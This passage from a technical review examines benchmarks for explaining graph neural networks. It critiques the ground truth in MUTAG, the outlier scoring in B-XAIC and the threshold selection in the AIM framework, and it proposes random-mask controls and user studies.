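| GC | Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.96 |

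GESN, GIN and GC were all 100% accurate. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN uses the average degree, while GIN and GC use the motif. The figures support this for GESN and GIN, but with both explainers, GC's explanations fit the high-degree nodes better than the motif.

The same shortcut is open to structural masks, because the extra edge in a house raises the response of almost any unlabelled random-walk mask.

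A high score can also be misleading. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a test of PGExplainer on a deliberately biased network. The explanations still matched the motif closely, much as they did for an unbiased network, so the score did not reveal the bias. Some explanations also score well without using the network at all. In *GraphFramEx*, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) found that personalised PageRank did best on synthetic benchmarks. It ranks nodes by how often a random walk visits them, with the walk repeatedly returning to its starting node, so it would give the same ranking for an untrained network.

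For mutagenicity, the ground truth is doubtful. Every MUTAG compound contains a nitro group, and Müller and colleagues reached 89% accuracy on the dataset with a simple rule based on counting node degrees, about the same as GIN's 88% in their tests. The larger Mutagenicity dataset includes compounds without nitro groups, but Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, point out that experimental labels may depend on subtler factors than the known groups. If a network picks up one of these factors, such as a ring system that affects how the compound mixes with water, the benchmark counts the correct explanation as an error.

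### Real molecules with rule-based labels

B-XAIC avoids uncertain chemistry by using real molecules and artificial labels. Proszewska and colleagues sampled 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and labelled them by seven rules. A molecule is positive if it contains:

- a boron atom;
- a phosphorus atom;
- a halogen atom (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine);
- an indole, which is a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring containing nitrogen;
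- any of 480 patterns known as PAINS, which cause false positives in drug screening;
- more than four rings;
- a ring of more than six atoms.

The rule also determines which atoms and bonds count as the explanation. In the boron task, 97.8% of the molecules contain no boron, so no atom or bond in them should stand out. Older benchmarks give no score for such cases. B-XAIC tests whether any atom's importance is an outlier, meaning more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the scores. If the middle half runs from 0.2 to 0.3, an atom with a score above 0.45 or below 0.05 fails the test. This is a fair way to score a network that treats one class as the absence of a pattern.

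The table shows node-level results for explanations of GIN, averaged over the tasks.

| Explainer | Pattern present (AUC) | Pattern absent (share without outliers) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Deconvolution | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The methods that locate a pattern best also tend to highlight something when no pattern is present. PGExplainer is the most extreme example. It scores only edges and had the highest edge AUC (0.72), but it passed the outlier test on just 2% of molecules without the pattern. A method that gives every atom the same importance always passes the outlier test, but its AUC would be 0.5 when a pattern is present, so the two columns have to be read together.

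These results show a fault in the explainers only if GIN learned the rules. Its weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class, is at least 92.9% on every task. For large rings, however, the score drops to 70.0% when both classes are given equal weight. Proszewska and colleagues also tested GIN after replacing the atoms of each true pattern with carbon. The F1 score fell from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole and from 94.0% to 39.6% for PAINS. For indole, this shows that GIN relies on the nitrogen, but not that it recognises the rings, because the replacement leaves them in place.

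The benchmark also retains the problem that a molecule can contain several copies of a substructure when one is enough to determine the label. In a molecule with three fluorine atoms, any one makes the halogen label positive, but the benchmark counts all three as the explanation.

ProtGNN, the only prototype model in the tests, is built on GIN but was much less accurate than GIN alone on PAINS (62.6% against 91.9% with equal class weights) and on counting rings (78.7% against 99.5%). The tests included no network with structural masks. The ring tasks would be hard for such a network because a random-walk mask of six carbons in one ring gives the same responses as a mask of two separate three-carbon rings, and because a one-hop neighbourhood cannot contain any of the large rings.

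### Ten measurements for networks with masks

*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) presents AIM, a framework that covers accuracy, instance-level explanations (the nodes highlighted in one input) and model-level explanations (the structural masks or prototypes). All ten scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Property | How AIM measures it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of highlighted nodes | IoU with the true nodes |
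| Accuracy of masks | Edits between each true motif and the nearest mask |
| Sufficiency | Keep the highlighted nodes and a random half of the rest, then check that the prediction stays the same |
| Necessity | Remove the highlighted nodes and a random half of the rest, then check that the prediction changes |
| Robustness (two scores) | Change about 10% of the node features or edges outside the explanation, and compare the highlighted nodes |
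| Consistency | Explain the same graph twice and compare the highlighted nodes |
| Correctness (two scores) | Randomise the masks' node features or edges, and check that the highlighted nodes change |
| Redundancy | Rank correlation between the responses of different masks |

Six of the scores need highlighted nodes, which a mask network doesn't directly provide, and so do the two correctness scores. Proszewska and Siddharth therefore built SHAPExplainer, which works in two steps. First, it uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among contributors, to divide the predicted class's score among the masks. If the network sums its responses, each mask's share then goes to the nodes in proportion to their responses:

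$$w_v = \sum_i \phi_i\, \frac{z_i(v)}{\sum_u z_i(u)},$$

where $\phi_i$ is the share of mask $i$. Take the two triangles joined by an edge, where a triangle mask gives responses of 48 at the two joining nodes and 36 at the other four. If the mask adds 5 to the score, each joining node gets 1 and each of the others gets 0.75. The joining nodes look more important, although all six nodes lie on exactly one triangle. SHAPExplainer passes on whatever bias the kernel has.

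Proszewska and Siddharth tested six models on two synthetic, two biochemical and two social datasets. Three of the datasets have ground truth for the highlighted nodes:

| Model | BA-2Motifs (IoU) | BAMultiShapes (IoU) | MUTAG (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.51 ± 0.11 | 0.21 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.03 |
| Graph attention network | 0.26 ± 0.10 | 0.17 ± 0.05 | 0.73 ± 0.06 |
| ProtGNN | 0.33 ± 0.06 | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.65 ± 0.02 |
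| GKNN | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.17 ± 0.11 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |
| KerGNN | 0.33 ± 0.12 | 0.10 ± 0.06 | 0.76 ± 0.04 |
| XGKN | 0.50 ± 0.11 | 0.31 ± 0.09 | 0.80 ± 0.02 |

Learning graphs as parameters did not generally produce better explanations of individual predictions. GIN has no readable parts, yet with a post-hoc explainer it did as well as GKNN and better than KerGNN on BA-2Motifs. XGKN led only on BAMultiShapes. These scores are also less impressive than they may look, because highlighting an entire BA-2Motifs graph would score 0.20, since five of its 25 nodes are in the motif. The same baseline would be useful for MUTAG, because a ring and its nitro groups can make up most of a small molecule.

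The scores depend on the explainer as much as on the model. On BA-2Motifs, XGKN scored 0.50 with SHAPExplainer but 0.10 with Integrated Gradients, which is worse than highlighting everything. GKNN scored 0.49 with SHAPExplainer and 0.20 with a general method for estimating Shapley values. The table shows each model with a favourable explainer, so it compares model-explainer pairs rather than models alone.

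It also uses a favourable threshold. Proszewska and Siddharth tried nine cut-offs for turning importance values into a set of nodes and kept the one with the highest IoU, which requires knowing the correct nodes. Raising XGKN's cut-off by one step lowered its score from 0.50 to 0.38 on BA-2Motifs and from 0.31 to 0.20 on BAMultiShapes. They report that a t-test found no significant differences between thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with the t-value of about 3 that their means and standard deviations over ten splits give for both drops.

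Among the measures that need no ground truth, ProtGNN did better than existing mask networks on sufficiency and necessity but worse on robustness to small changes in the input. XGKN did better than the earlier mask networks on necessity and on how strongly its highlighted nodes depend on its masks.

### Controls for structural masks

AIM tests mask edges by removing each existing edge with probability 0.5 and adding each missing one with probability 0.5. Every possible edge then has a 50% chance of being present, regardless of the original mask, so the test replaces the trained edges with random ones. The highlighted nodes barely changed for KerGNN and GKNN, which means random edges selected them almost as well as trained ones did. However, AIM doesn't retrain the prediction head for this test or report the network's accuracy with random edges.

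A fuller control would freeze random masks from the start, train only the head, and compare the accuracy with that of a fully trained network. If the frozen masks did equally well, accuracy would not be evidence that training had found meaningful shapes. None of the structural-mask papers discussed above reports this comparison. The closest result is GESN's perfect accuracy on BA-2Motifs with random message-passing weights. Frozen masks should match trained ones with a random-walk kernel on whole unlabelled graphs, because a mask's shape only rescales its response. The control would be most useful for the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel and labelled molecules, where the outcome is much less predictable.

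Random masks would also give a baseline for the edit-distance score. Of the 1,024 possible five-node masks, 132 are either a five-node cycle or one edit away from it. A set of 16 random masks has an 89% chance of containing at least one of these. An untrained network could therefore appear to have learned the cycle almost perfectly. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar problem in image networks, where some explanation methods behave like detectors of edges in the image, and their pictures can look convincing for the wrong reasons.

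Benchmarks also don't adequately test whether repeated training runs learn the same masks. AIM's consistency score compares highlighted nodes, and the comparison by Cosmo and colleagues used only two runs per dataset. A stronger study would train perhaps 20 networks from different random starts, pair up masks across networks, and measure the edit distance within each pair. The baseline would be the distance between random masks with the same numbers of edges and node labels, since any two masks made mostly of carbon look somewhat alike. The study should also compare how the paired masks respond to the same molecules. If masks with different shapes responded the same way, the runs would have learned the same feature, and the exact shape of each mask would be arbitrary.

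There is also little evidence about whether people can use such drawings. *GraphXAIN* (2024) presents a method that writes narratives to explain graph networks. In its user study, 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners rated six examples on qualities such as satisfaction and convincingness. The examples did not involve learned masks, and a convincing explanation can be wrong. In a study of masks, chemists could use the drawings from a trained network to predict its output for new molecules. A second group would get random masks with the same atoms. If both groups predicted equally well, the chemists would have learned nothing useful about the network from the trained shapes.
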